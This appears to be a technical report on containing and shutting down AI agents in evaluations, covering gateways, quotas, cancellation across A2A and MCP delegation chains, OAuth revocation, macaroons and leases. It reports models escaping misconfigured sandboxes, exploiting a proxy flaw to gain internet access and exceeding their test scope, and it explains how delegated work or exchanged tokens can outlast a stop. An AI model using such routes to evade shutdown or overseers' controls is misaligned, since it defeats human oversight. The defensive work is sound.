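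Requiring a person to approve the cut-off adds to the delay. At 2 actions a second, five minutes of deliberation would let through another 600 actions. It is better for the gateway to refuse automatically and for a person to decide afterwards whether to restore access, since the operator can repeat a test stopped by mistake. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July 2026, and an hour at the same rate would allow 7,200 actions. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so most of the delay in that case too came before the alert.

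The rate may also be much higher than 2 a second. If A writes a program that calls the ticketing service 50 times a second, 1,750 calls get through in the same 35 seconds. A quota limits the damage even if the monitor misses everything. If A's credential allows only 200 refunds, the service will reject the 201st. A time limit on the run is much looser, since a 20-hour limit like the one in *RECREATIONWORLD* would allow 144,000 actions at 2 a second.

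### What Anthropic and AISI have changed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real systems from a misconfigured test environment run by another company. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic has since added a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, to its internal evaluations. It checks for models that aggressively probe the test environment, try to escape, or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the block comes first, it isn't delayed by the human's response time. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation.

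Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, including the strict allowlist described above. Before a test, the evaluator should have the model try to break out of the sandbox, without internet access and under close human supervision. During the test, a monitor should follow the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and end the test if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

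When Anthropic published the post, it was still fixing sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Some high-risk training environments remained paused until staff could review them, and others were waiting for a new version of the classifier. Anthropic was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It had no general solution for tests that need the internet, and planned to work out with each evaluator whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that exceeded its scope.

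AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. First, it would control internet access more tightly and require staff to justify it for each evaluation. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and set out to add them to its cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests hacking skills. Second, it would add monitoring that could flag or block actions during a run. Third, it would review how it designs evaluations and their environments.

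AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), an update of 1 October, reports that AISI has made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI can now resume most of its evaluation activity, and it describes the work so far as a first phase.

The operator of the ticketing test can't copy all of these controls, because only the vendor can block A's tool calls inside the harness or monitor A's reasoning. The operator can put a similar classifier in its gateway, but it can check only A's calls to the ticketing service. If A first tries something suspicious on another company's system, the classifier won't detect it.

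### Can an agent attack the gateway?

A gateway is software that processes whatever an agent sends it, so an agent may find a flaw in it. According to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, models in OpenAI's July test gained internet access by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in a proxy that stored software packages. A gateway can even make an environment less safe if it has connections or credentials that the agent lacks.

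This is a good reason to give the gateway as little access as possible. For example, a package store doesn't need an internet connection if the operator fills it before the test instead of having it fetch software on request. A separate firewall can restrict the gateway's traffic, so that an agent that takes over the gateway doesn't gain access to the whole network. A firewall in front of the gateway is useful against A, because it can drop traffic from the vendor's addresses before the gateway processes it.

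Operators can also look for flaws before an agent finds them. In March 2026, AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. In July, it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. These tests will miss flaws that only a more capable model could find, so the operator still needs a second control that works if the gateway fails.

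### Does a tight boundary distort the test?

If an evaluator blocks every difficult route, a test may underestimate what an attacker could do with the agent. AISI considered this when it allowed internet access. Limits on the length of a run can have a similar effect. AISI found that raising the usual caps on agents' computing power changes the capability a test measures, and a quota on actions might also affect it.

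Hsu and Lu tested whether the way an agent reaches its tools affects its success. They gave four models the same eighteen retail tasks and varied who held the tools. In one arrangement, a single known intermediary held all of them. In another, six participants held different tools, and the agent had to find out who could do what. All four models succeeded less often with six participants, although the difference was statistically clear for only two. The success rate of the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by 0.11 to 0.65. In exploratory comparisons, five of the six pairs of models could be told apart in the six-participant arrangement, but none could in the arrangements with centralised access.

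So the way an agent gets access can change how models compare. In this case, the agent had to find and ask the holder of each tool differently, but the code that checked the tool calls stayed the same, which means the result is not evidence against gateways. A gateway that forwards permitted calls unaltered should have little effect on the score, as long as it permits everything the task requires.

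A boundary control that blocks something the task requires can encourage the behaviour it is there to contain. Anthropic reports that agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the target is offline or the task is impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope, though agents also overstepped when their instructions were correct. Both organisations now call for checks that a task can be solved as intended. The operator should run that check with every boundary control switched on.

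Diario TI reports a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to widen agents' access in stages. They would start on simulated networks with artificial targets, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations. The ticketing test can stay at the first stage, because A needs only a mock help desk with invented customers. It is harder to simulate the open internet for a test of what an agent could do there.

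## Does a request to stop reach agents several hops away?

A request to stop reaches B and C only if each agent before them passes it on, and neither of the two protocols in this example requires that. B and C work on their own companies' servers and data, so they use nothing that the operator could withhold. The operator can only ask A to stop and rely on A to ask B, and on B to ask C.

Suppose the operator gave A the disputed refund as an A2A task, and A gave B the fraud check the same way. B reaches C through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that agents use mainly to call tools. The third company offers its payment search as a tool, so B may not know that an agent runs the search.

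### From the operator to A, and from A to B

In A2A, whoever assigns a task is the client, and the agent that receives it is the server. The server gives the task an ID, which the client sends back to cancel the task. The client can also attach metadata, meaning any extra information. Under version 1.0 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server attempts to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". The task may already have finished, or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. The server returns the task's updated state or an error.

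A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It then accepts no more messages and, according to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, can't restart. However, the client can open a new task with the same context identifier, a label that groups related work. A could therefore cancel B's fraud check and request it again a second later without breaking the protocol.

The cancellation rules apply only to the task that the client names. They do not require A to cancel the task it gave B or to tell the operator that B exists, which is consistent with the protocol's principle of opaque execution. A well-designed agent would cancel the fraud check anyway, because nobody needs the result any more, but A's vendor may not have built it to do so.

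### From B to C

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. In its release post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that each request is now independent of the others, with no lasting session between client and server. B's call to C can take two forms.

In an ordinary call over the web, B keeps a connection open while it waits for the answer. If B closes the connection, the Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules require the server to treat this as cancellation. The rules only recommend ("should") that the server then stop processing, and they allow it to ignore the cancellation if it cannot cancel the request.

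Under *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, C's server can immediately return a task ID for longer work, and B checks back later for the result. B requests cancellation by sending the task ID. The server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and it may end as completed instead of cancelled. B can delete its own record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, without checking whether the work stopped.

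If the second company kills B's process, B's connections close. This cancels an ordinary call to C, but a task continues, because tasks are designed partly to survive lost connections. C's server decides whether a call becomes a task, so B can rule out tasks only by declining to support them at all.

| | A2A 1.0 task | MCP 2026-07-28, ordinary call over the web | MCP 2026-07-28, task |
|---|---|---|---|
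| How the caller cancels | Sends the task ID, with optional metadata | Closes the connection | Sends the task ID |
| What the receiver must do | Attempt to cancel, then return the task's state or an error | Treat the disconnection as cancellation | Acknowledge the request |
| When work may continue | If the attempt fails | If the receiver cannot cancel the request | If the receiver decides not to stop |
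| Final states | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | None defined | Completed, failed, cancelled |
| Duty in the cancellation rules to pass the request on | None | None | None |

A server that accepts a cancellation may still be unable to carry it out. Model Context Protocol's software kit for the Ruby programming language gives a tool a cancellation marker but does not forcibly end its code, so long-running tools have to check the marker and stop themselves. If the payment search never checks, it runs to the end, and the server only withholds the answer.

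### Where the request gets lost

The operator knows only A, so if A doesn't forward the request, the operator can't send it to any other agent. Learning B's address wouldn't help much, because A2A's method for listing tasks returns only those the caller has permission to see. Even if the operator had the ID of B's task, B's server could return the same error it returns for a task that doesn't exist.

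The operator could call the second company instead, but the staff there may not be able to find the work. B's records show a fraud check for A's vendor and may not mention the operator. Likewise, C's records show B, because an MCP request identifies the client that sent it. If B is running a thousand checks for the same vendor and the operator can give only its own run number, the staff would have to stop all thousand or guess which one to stop.

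Sometimes there is no task to cancel, because A2A lets an agent answer a message without creating one. An agent can also finish its task while work it started continues. Suppose B reports that it has found no fraud and marks its task completed, but has left C running a deeper search. If A then tries to cancel B's task, B's server correctly replies that it can't cancel a completed task, and C keeps searching.

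A confirmation can also come too early, because A can report its task as canceled once it has stopped working on the ticket, even if it has not yet contacted B. In MCP, an acknowledgement shows only that the server received the request. According to Google Cloud's *Method* page on cancelling A2A tasks, the caller should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, so a lack of updates isn't evidence that C has stopped. Confirming that delegated work has ended takes a separate procedure.

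If B's server is down when A's request arrives, C keeps searching and A has to try again later. If A's vendor has shut A down by then, nobody retries. B may also lose its record of the tasks it gave C if it crashes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, the current version of the protocol no longer has a method for listing tasks. B would then be unable to find out from C's server what is still running. For this reason, the extension advises clients to store task IDs where they will survive a crash.

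Finally, the chain can grow while the request is travelling along it. B might send a cancellation to every delegate on its list, and then a part of its program that is still running might open another task for C.

### What researchers have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a cancellation request gets through a chain of agents at different companies. Two studies from 2026 measured related failures, one inside individual agent frameworks and the other in a network the researchers ran themselves.

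*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, the software packages developers use to build harnesses. The tests used small programs with no language model, so the results depend only on the framework. One test cancelled a run while a tool was working. In all six frameworks, under at least one configuration, the tool's action still took effect after the caller had learned of the cancellation. This happened in the five Python frameworks when the tool ran on a separate worker thread, but three of them stopped cleanly when the tool ran as code that Python can interrupt. LangGraph.js, the only JavaScript framework tested, let even that kind of tool finish.

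Khan ranks these failures below the approval-gate failures the study also found, since each involves only one action in progress. But in a chain, that action could be a call to another agent. If B's tool is about to send C a search when A cancels, the search can still go out after B has reported that it stopped. C then starts a task that nobody upstream expects.

Khan's tests show that this can happen, but not how often it does in real use. The tests also covered a fix, a gate outside the framework that holds every action until it has checked whether the run is still active. The gate blocked every violation in the tests, but only because every action had to pass through it. B's company could install such a gate, but the operator could not install it for them.

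*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied how a faulty output spreads from one agent to others. In its smart-home test, a planning agent writes a schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and switches a lamp on and off. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users, blocking the planner's output had no effect on the lamp because the assistant had already read the schedule. An average of 13 faulty commands still took effect in each run, the same as with no intervention.

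A cancellation request that passes from each agent to its delegates can also miss an agent that has only read a shared file. Cancelling queued actions wouldn't have been enough either. When the alert came, 76 harmful actions were still preventable, and the agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet started.

Zhan and colleagues report that, across their main tests, the controls built into A2A and LangGraph either contained at most a third of the faults or preserved at most 16% of the work without redoing it. They were comparing these controls with their own system, which they designed to preserve healthy work. An operator ending a test may care less about lost work than about the low containment rate. But that rate is for faults spreading in the researchers' test systems, so it is not a direct estimate of how many third-party agents would ignore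 a stop request.

### Thirty-nine agents

Small failures add up as a stop request passes from agent to agent. Suppose A delegates to three agents, each of them delegates to three more, and each of those to three more, so there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 agents below A. A has stopped and sent a stop request to its three delegates. Each agent that receives the request obeys and forwards it with probability 0.95, independently of the others. This probability is invented, because nobody has published the real one.

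All 39 agents stop only if none of them fails:

0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.135, or about 14%

The expected number of agents still running depends on each agent's chance of stopping. An agent at the third level stops only if both agents above it forward the request and it obeys, so its chance of stopping is 0.95³, or about 86%.

| Level below A | Agents | Chance that each stops | Expected number still running |
|---|---|---|---|
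| 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 27 | 86% | 3.85 |
| All | 39 | | 4.88 |

About 5 agents are therefore expected to keep running, most of them at the bottom. If an agent at the bottom ignores the request, only that agent continues, but if one of A's direct delegates ignores it, the 12 agents below that delegate continue too.

Independence means that one agent's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. This is unlikely to hold in practice, because agents often share a hosting company or a framework, and one outage or bug can affect many of them at once. At the opposite extreme, a single shared fault occurs 5% of the time and makes every agent ignore the request. All 39 then stop in 95% of cases, and the expected number still running falls to about 2. But the chance that none of them stops rises to 1 in 20. It was 1 in 8,000 with independent failures, because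 all three of A's direct delegates had to fail. So if failures cluster, the independent model underestimates both the chance that every agent stops, which it puts at 14%, and the chance that none does.

Repeating the request helps if the failures are lost messages. If each sender tries a second time and the two attempts are independent, each agent's chance of stopping rises to 99.75%, and the chance that all 39 stop rises to about 91%. A second attempt doesn't help if an agent ignores such requests or is running a tool that its framework can't interrupt.

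### An identifier that travels with the work

The operator can give the test run an identifier and require every agent to copy it into each task it delegates. B's and C's records would then contain the identifier, so staff at either company could find all the work that belongs to the run. A2A allows metadata in the message that assigns a task, so the identifier can be included there. If it were included only in the cancellation request, B would have nothing to match it against. Some services also wouldn't accept it in that request. Google Cloud, for example, requires the request body to be empty.

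With an identifier, the operator can contact B's company directly without going through A. But if the company cancels work for anyone who quotes the right identifier, a stranger could sabotage a test. So the company also has to check that the sender has authority over the run, which raises the question of what credentials to pass along the chain.

If the operator's own agent starts the chain, the operator can record the task IDs itself. When the grader checks on an MCP task, the request carries the task ID in a header that the operator's gateway can read without opening the message. The gateway can store these IDs so the operator can send cancellations if the grader has crashed. This covers only tasks the grader opened directly, so the operator would still depend on B to cancel its task with C.

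### Deadlines inherited from the parent task

A deadline can stop work without a message, provided no agent gives a delegate more time than the agent itself has left. If the operator gives A until 14:30, A might give B until 14:28, and B might give C until 14:26, which leaves each agent time to use the results. If B's server then goes offline, C still stops at 14:26.

In the example with 39 agents, suppose every agent has a deadline, and each one still running at its deadline stops with probability 0.95, again independently. The expected number still running falls from about 5 to about 0.25, and the chance that all have stopped rises from 14% to about 80%. A deadline helps this much because it doesn't depend on the agents further up the chain, so it applies even to an agent that never received the request.

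The drawback is that if the alert comes at 14:05, C can go on searching for another 21 minutes. Shorter deadlines reduce this wait but interrupt legitimate work, unless the parent can extend them while the test is running normally. If an extension is then lost, work that should have continued stops, but in a test that is usually less harmful than letting an agent run too long.

The server sets the time-to-live of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) task and can leave it unlimited. When it expires, the server may discard the task, but MCP's tasks extension doesn't require the server to stop the underlying work.

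Software that supports deadlines may not enforce them fully. In three of the six frameworks Khan tested, a tool's action took effect after the caller received a timeout error. A fourth, CrewAI, reported the timeout only after the late work finished. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided the problem by not attaching its own timeout to a tool it couldn't interrupt.

Zhan and colleagues built a system that enforces limits on each machine instead. An agent can delegate only through a background program on its host. The program applies a deadline and a quota to the new task and ends the task if it exceeds either, even if the agent doesn't cooperate. But every host has to run this program, so the operator could rely on it only after B's and C's companies both installed it.

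### Fewer agents and fewer hops

Limiting delegation improves the odds without making any single agent more reliable. The table below uses the same probability of 0.95 and no deadlines.

| Limit on delegation | Agents below A | Chance that all stop | Expected number still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, three delegates each | 39 | 14% | 4.9 |
| Three levels, two delegates each | 14 | 49% | 1.6 |
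| Two levels, three delegates each | 12 | 54% | 1.0 |
| One level, three delegates | 3 | 86% | 0.15 |

A limit on depth isn't enough alone, because an agent could still delegate to hundreds of others at one level. The operator can cap the number of agents that can be added across the whole chain, and agents divide that allowance as they delegate. If the cap is five, A can use one place for B, let B add one more agent, and keep the other three. As with deadlines, the hosts have to enforce the cap, since an agent could otherwise ignore it or pass on a larger one.

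The last row of the table covers a ban on onward delegation, under which A may bring in other agents but those agents may not bring in more. In the ticketing test, B would have to search the payment records itself. The second company can enforce the ban by blocking B's outgoing calls to other agents, but the operator has to trust the company's word that it has done so.

A stricter ban would keep A from delegating at all. The operator could then supply a mock fraud checker inside the environment and kill it directly when needed. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system with this kind of direct control, in which a manager agent cancels a running subtask and the system kills its process. But by default, subtasks that were waiting for the cancelled one go ahead as if it had finished, so the manager has to cancel or change them separately.

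Replacing B makes the test less realistic if the vendor's product normally relies on B for fraud checks. An operator that needs a realistic score may have to accept B, ban any delegation beyond it, and get a direct contact at the second company before the test starts.

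## Can withdrawing permissions stop a whole chain of agents?

When the operator withdraws a permission, every agent that relies on it loses access, however many hops away the agent is, as long as the service checks that the permission is still valid. Unlike a cancellation request, this doesn't require the agents to cooperate. But the payment search belongs to the third company, whose server will keep accepting B's credential because the operator didn't issue it.

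Revoking agents' permissions is still an unsolved problem in practice. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop on managing AI incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that participants worried that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services. The workshop report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention.

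### Bearer tokens and revocation

Many web services control access through OAuth 2.0, a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. An authorisation server issues a token to a program, called the client, which sends it with each request to a service. The token is usually a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that any holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If agent A sends its token to agent B, B can use it immediately.

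A client often holds both an access token, which it sends to the service, and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires authorisation servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, a client whose refresh token has been revoked can still use the service until its access token expires.

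How quickly revocation takes effect also depends on what the token contains. Some tokens are self-contained, so a service can accept them without contacting the issuer. A revoked token of this kind keeps working until it expires, unless the issuer has a way to alert the service. Other tokens are references that the service has to look up with the issuer each time. Revoking a reference takes effect at the next lookup, although Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the revocation may reach some of the issuer's servers later than others.

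Under the token revocation specification, a client can ask a server to revoke only tokens issued to that client. The operator therefore can't ask the second company's authorisation server to revoke B's database token. The operator can revoke any token its own server issued, because an issuer may invalidate tokens to counter a security threat. Whether revoking one token also revokes related tokens depends largely on the server's policy.

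The server also returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one it doesn't recognise. If the vendor sends the wrong token, the reply will look like a successful revocation.

### Checking with the issuer on every request

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardises the lookup. The service sends the token to the authorisation server, which reports whether it is "active". An active token is generally one that the server issued and that hasn't expired or been revoked.

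In the ticketing test, the operator runs both the service and its authorisation server. If the service checks every request this way, a revoked token stops working there at the next request, whether A, B or anyone else sends it. Only operations already under way could still finish, and a second check just before the service commits a refund would stop some of them.

A service can cache the authorisation server's response about whether a token is valid, so that it doesn't have to query the server every time. Richer warns that a revoked token can then keep working for a while, and says that highly sensitive environments can turn caching off.

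A live check gives the operator control only if the operator's server provides the answer. Suppose the ticketing service accepts tokens from the vendor's authorisation server, so that the vendor's agents can use their existing accounts. The service would then check with the vendor's server whether A's token is active, and the vendor would decide when it stops being active. To keep control, the operator can accept only its own tokens, or have the service check the operator's list of blocked agents first.

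### Exchanging one token for another

A could exchange its ticketing token for one that lets B read only the disputed ticket, instead of giving B the original. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a client can present a token to an authorisation server and receive a different one, perhaps for another service or with narrower permissions.

The new token can record who is acting for whom in a field called "act", which names the current actor and nests earlier actors inside it. If A delegates to B and B to C, C's token can name C, with B inside that entry and A inside B's. The specification also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the party whose rights it carries, so B's requests would look like A's in the operator's logs.

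The nested record is useful for an investigation but not for refusing access. Under the specification, services must base access decisions only on a token's main fields and its current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". A service that follows this rule can't refuse C merely because A appears in the history. The operator could instead put the test run's identifier in a main field and have its service refuse every token with that identifier.

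Revoking the original token may not affect the new one. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens, and the protocol does not generally pass a revocation from one to the other. The new token can also last longer. One example in the specification exchanges a token valid for under 27 minutes for one that lasts an hour. The server can also issue a refresh token to a client that needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. This is useful for a job that runs while the user is offline, but it also lets an agent keep its access after the original token is revoked.

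The operator can record each token exchange on its own authorisation server and revoke all the resulting tokens together, but it can't do this for exchanges on another company's server.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can narrow but not widen. The holder can add restrictions, called caveats, such as "only ticket 52" or "until 14:05", without contacting the issuer.

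The design relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a new message, and the code doesn't reveal the key. The ticketing service starts with a secret key *K* and uses each code as the key for the next:

s₀ = HMAC(K, run identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only ticket 52")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 14:05")

A's macaroon contains the run identifier, both caveats and the final code, s₂. To make a read-only version for B, A adds the caveat "read only" and replaces s₂ with s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "read only"). B can add more caveats in the same way, but it can't remove "read only" because that would require s₂, which B can't work out from s₃. When B makes a request, the service uses *K* to recompute the codes and then checks that every caveat holds.

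Because every caveat must hold, the earliest expiry time applies. If B adds "until 14:30" to a macaroon for C, C still loses access at 14:05. In a talk on using macaroons as OAuth tokens, Madden (2024) describes introspection that reports this earliest time. The ticketing service enforces this limit, so unlike the task deadlines discussed earlier, it doesn't depend on B's or C's host.

The operator can also give each run its own key and delete that key to stop the run. The service then rejects every macaroon made with the key, including those held by agents the operator doesn't know about.

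Macaroons have drawbacks. A can create one for B without leaving any record with the operator. They are still bearer credentials, so A could give B its own, wider macaroon. In the usual design, only the service that created a macaroon can verify it, so the ticketing service's macaroons have no effect on the payment search. Madden also lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

### Leases

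With a lease, access ends by default unless the issuer renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. While its lease lasted, a computer could read its copy of a file without checking with the server for changes. Before changing the file, the server needed approval from every computer with a lease on that file. If a computer was unreachable, the server waited for that computer's lease to expire.

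An operator can treat an unreachable agent the same way, by refusing to renew its credential and waiting for it to expire. This works even during a network failure, when a revocation message might not arrive.

Leases depend on accurate clocks. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a computer with a slow clock could keep using a lease that had already expired. An agent can't extend a credential by changing its own clock, because the service checks the expiry time against the service's clock. If that clock is behind, though, access lasts longer by the same amount.

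### How long can access last after a stop?

Suppose each token is valid for *L* minutes, and services accept it without a live check until it expires. After the operator orders a stop, the agents make *k* more exchanges at authorisation servers that haven't received the order.

In the worst case, an agent receives a token just before the stop, so the token works for another *L* minutes. Just before it expires, the agent exchanges it. If the new token has a fresh lifetime, it works until 2*L* minutes after the stop. Each further exchange adds up to *L* minutes, so the longest that access can last is:

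L + kL = (k + 1)L

Now suppose that a child token, meaning one obtained from another token, can't expire later than its parent. The first token expires within *L* minutes of the stop, so every later token in the chain must too. Access therefore lasts at most *L* minutes after the stop, however many exchanges there are.

With 5-minute tokens, three exchanges and a stop at 14:00, the worst case looks like this:

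| Token | Expires, if each exchange gives a fresh lifetime | Expires, if no child can outlive its parent |
|---|---|---|
| Held at the time of the stop | 14:05 | 14:05 |
| After the first exchange | 14:10 | 14:05 |
| After the second exchange | 14:15 | 14:05 |
| After the third exchange | 14:20 | 14:05 |

Access can last 20 minutes if each child agent's permissions start with a fresh lifetime, but only 5 minutes if they must expire no later than the parent's. At 2 actions a second, that allows 2,400 actions in the first case and 600 in the second.

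The operator doesn't control *k*. A longer chain gives more opportunities for exchanges, but a single agent can also exchange tokens repeatedly. If an authorisation server never receives notice of the stop and keeps issuing tokens with fresh lifetimes, access may never end.

Notifying the servers limits the delay. If they all stop issuing tokens within *D* minutes and each token lasts *L* minutes, the last token expires within *D* + *L* minutes, or 7 minutes when *D* = 2 and *L* = 5. Requiring each child token to expire no later than its parent gives a shorter maximum and works even if the notification never arrives.

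However, the limit is only as short as the lifetime of the first credential in the chain. If that credential is a refresh token valid for 30 days, an agent could keep getting new access tokens for 30 days, even though none would outlast the refresh token. The operator should therefore issue the first credential as a short lease and renew it only while the test is running.

The ticketing service avoids this wait if it checks every request with the operator's authorisation server. It then refuses the next request whatever *L* and *k* are, so only in-flight operations remain.

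### What A, B and C can still use

Suppose that the ticketing service makes this live check, and that the operator revokes A's token and every token derived from it. The agents and their companies may still hold several other credentials:

| Credential | Issued and checked by | After the operator's revocation |
|---|---|---|
| A's token for the ticketing service | Operator | Refused at the next request |
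| B's token for the disputed ticket | Operator | Refused at the next request |
| The vendor's key for A's model | Model provider | Still works |
| A's credential for sending tasks to B | Second company | Still works |
| B's token for its company's database | Second company | Still works |
| B's credential for the payment search | Third company | Still works |

B can no longer open the ticket, but it can continue the fraud check with details it has already read. It can query its own company's database, ask C for more searches and accept new tasks from A. To stop this, the second company could revoke B's database token and A's credential for sending tasks. The third company could refuse B's credential for the payment search. Each company has to learn of the stop and decide to act.

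The third company could also agree in advance to let the operator control access to the search. Birgisson and colleagues describe third-party caveats, which require the holder of a macaroon to present proof from another service. The third company could give B a macaroon that works only with recent proof from the operator that the test is still running. If each proof lasted one minute, B would lose access to the search within a minute after the operator stopped issuing them.

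The third company would have to include that caveat when it created the macaroon. If B added the caveat, it could keep the original macaroon and use that instead. Even with the caveat, a search that C had already started could continue, because the caveat only controls new search requests.

### Proposals for chains of agents

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026, which are proposals rather than adopted standards, would make OAuth's record of a delegation chain more reliable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and validating the path from one agent to the next. They define six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain a token discloses. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) proposes a field for structured delegation records, separate from "act".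 McGuinness (2026) proposes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* a consistent way to represent agents that act for users across companies.

Such records could show the operator that C exists and which company to call. They wouldn't stop C unless the services it uses also checked for revocation.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing research proposal called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, its children lose their permissions after a limited "zombie window", provided that certain assumptions about timing and keys hold. This would help if the vendor shut A down before A had told B to stop. But if A were misbehaving and still running, its proofs would maintain B's permissions. The operator would therefore need to be at the top of the hierarchy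 and provide a signal that it could withhold.

Revocation is more complicated when an agent has permission from two sources. Suppose A and the operator's grader have both authorised B to read tickets. *VERA* (2026) presents a way to revoke one link in such a network without removing permissions an agent still holds through another. Revoking the link from A to B would leave B with the access the grader gave it.

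That precision suits a business that wants to remove one agent without disrupting others. It could be a mistake in an emergency stop, because B could keep reading tickets and pass them to A. The operator would do better to revoke every permission issued for the run, including the grader's.

Work started under a permission can continue after that permission is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that requires participating services to let such work finish, block it, or attach it to another permission that is still valid.

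Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many seconds it takes to revoke permissions along a chain of agents at different companies. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) comes closest, with a simulation that measures time in abstract units called ticks. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a payment agent in a network of ten agents with three levels of delegation. Each message takes 10 ticks, and services keep approving operations while the revocation spreads.

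In another scenario in the simulation, a single agent takes 100 actions per tick, messages take 5 ticks to arrive, and a lease lasts 60 ticks. The agent could take 500 actions before a revocation arrived, or 6,000 if it kept its access for the full lease. The simulation also includes credentials that limit the number of operations, like the refund quota described earlier, and in this scenario the limit is 50.

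### The cost of frequent checks and short leases

Checking permissions more often creates more traffic. Gray and Cheriton's formula for this traffic in their file system also applies to a service that stores introspection answers. If an agent makes *R* requests a second and the service reuses each answer for *t* seconds, each check covers the request that triggered it and, on average, *Rt* more, so the service makes *R*/(1 + *Rt*) checks a second.

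For A, at 2 requests a second, this gives:

| How long the service reuses an answer | Checks an hour | Longest a revoked token can work | Actions that could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7,200 | Until the next request | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 343 | 10 seconds | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 5 minutes | 600 |

The figures exclude operations already in progress. Storing answers for 10 seconds removes about 95% of the checks. Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern in their file system, where a 10-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth and longer leases reduced it little further. A large commercial service may need that reduction, but 2 checks a second is a small load for a test environment, so the operator can check every request.

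The more serious drawback is that a live check, like a gateway that fails closed, stops legitimate work as soon as the authorisation server goes down. Leases allow some time for repairs. If agents renew 5-minute leases every 2.5 minutes, each agent has at least 2.5 minutes left when the server fails, so a shorter outage doesn't interrupt any of them. After a 5-minute outage, every agent has lost access. The operator could use live checks for refunds and short leases for reading tickets, so that a brief fault wouldn't interrupt the whole test.

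Leases also help if the operator loses its records. Gray and Cheriton point out that a server recovering from a crash can wait for the length of the longest lease it had granted. An operator that has lost its list of tokens can likewise stop issuing and renewing them until the old ones have expired.

Neither live checks nor leases prevent an agent from copying a token. Revoking a token disables every copy, but an agent may already have exchanged its copy for a new token. Jones and colleagues warn that if an authorisation server doesn't verify the client's identity, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it. The operator should therefore require its server to verify the client before every exchange.

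A caveat can also restrict where a token works. Birgisson and colleagues describe a macaroon with a caveat that limits it to a single network address. If the operator limited A's macaroon to the vendor's address, B couldn't normally use a copy from the second company's servers. The restriction would fail if both companies sent their traffic through a shared proxy, because the ticketing service would receive A's and B's requests from the same address.

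## How is delegated work shut down in order, and how is it confirmed?

After the operator revokes every token for the ticketing test, B and C can continue work they have already begun, and a program that A started inside the environment may not need a token. The operator has to find this work, end the part it controls, ask other companies to end the rest, and check that all of it has stopped. The order matters because stopping an agent too early can start another task or destroy the only record of an earlier one.

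### Lu's coordinated shutdown

Lu describes a pattern for shutting down an environment that the evaluator controls. In the first step, before the test, the environment begins recording every task that an agent starts, schedules or delegates, and the permissions each task uses. Agents must not be able to alter these records, because an agent could otherwise protect a task from shutdown by deleting its entry.

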